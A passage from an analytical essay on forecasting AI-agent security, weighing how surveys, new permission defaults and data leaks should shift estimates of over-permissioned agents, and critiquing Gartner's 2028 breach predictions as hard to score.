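(11.7 + 10) / (30 + 50) ≈ 27%

The forecast would fall by 12 points. If all 50 agents belonged to one company, they would probably share templates and habits, so it might be better to count them as only 10 cases. The forecast would then fall to 34%.

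A repeat of the EMA survey should change the forecast much less. With two samples of about 200, the reported share of organisations with least-privilege access would have to rise from 33% to about 42% for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Even a clear rise might only mean that managers had learned which answer sounds responsible.

An announcement of a new default should change the two-year forecast by an amount that depends on whether the default covers existing agents, whether it applies to the identity that holds the permissions, and how easily an owner can reverse it. If people must reverse the default before an agent can do anything useful, the forecast should change only slightly.

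A single large leak should hardly change the estimate of how common excess access is, because with so many agents in use, some leaks will happen whether the share is 10% or 60%. A leak can still be informative if the investigation shows that a platform gave every customer the same excessive permission, as with Power Apps.

### Gartner's predictions for 2028

The research firm Gartner has published several predictions about AI security, and most would be hard to score. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI* (2024) reports Gartner's prediction that by 2028, 25% of enterprise breaches would be traceable to the abuse of AI agents by outsiders or malicious insiders. Gartner (2026) predicted in June that by 2028, 25% of breaches would come through "agent-based attack surfaces" because of poorly managed machine identities and policies that ignore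 context.

The two predictions share a percentage and a year but cover different events. A criminal who used an AI agent to find and empty an ordinary bucket would seem to count under the first but not the second, since the victim had no agent. Someone looking back from 2029 could pick whichever version came closer to what happened.

Neither prediction specifies a source for the breach count. Many companies never discover a breach or never publish its cause, so the percentage depends on which list is used. "By 2028" could mean during that year or over the whole period up to it. The second prediction also requires someone to decide whether poor identity management caused each breach, and investigators often find several causes. Neither prediction gives a probability. If "will" means certainty, the Brier score can only be 0 or 1, which is probably harsher than Gartner intended.

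A better prediction came in April 2026, when Gartner (2026) forecast that 25% of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. The prediction specifies a unit, a threshold and a period, and the 2025 figure implies that Gartner can somehow measure or estimate the rate. If Gartner used the same method in 2028 and published the result, anyone could compare the two figures. But counting minor incidents is still a problem, because companies that improve their monitoring will notice more of them. The figure could therefore rise from 9% to 25% even if the applications became no less secure.
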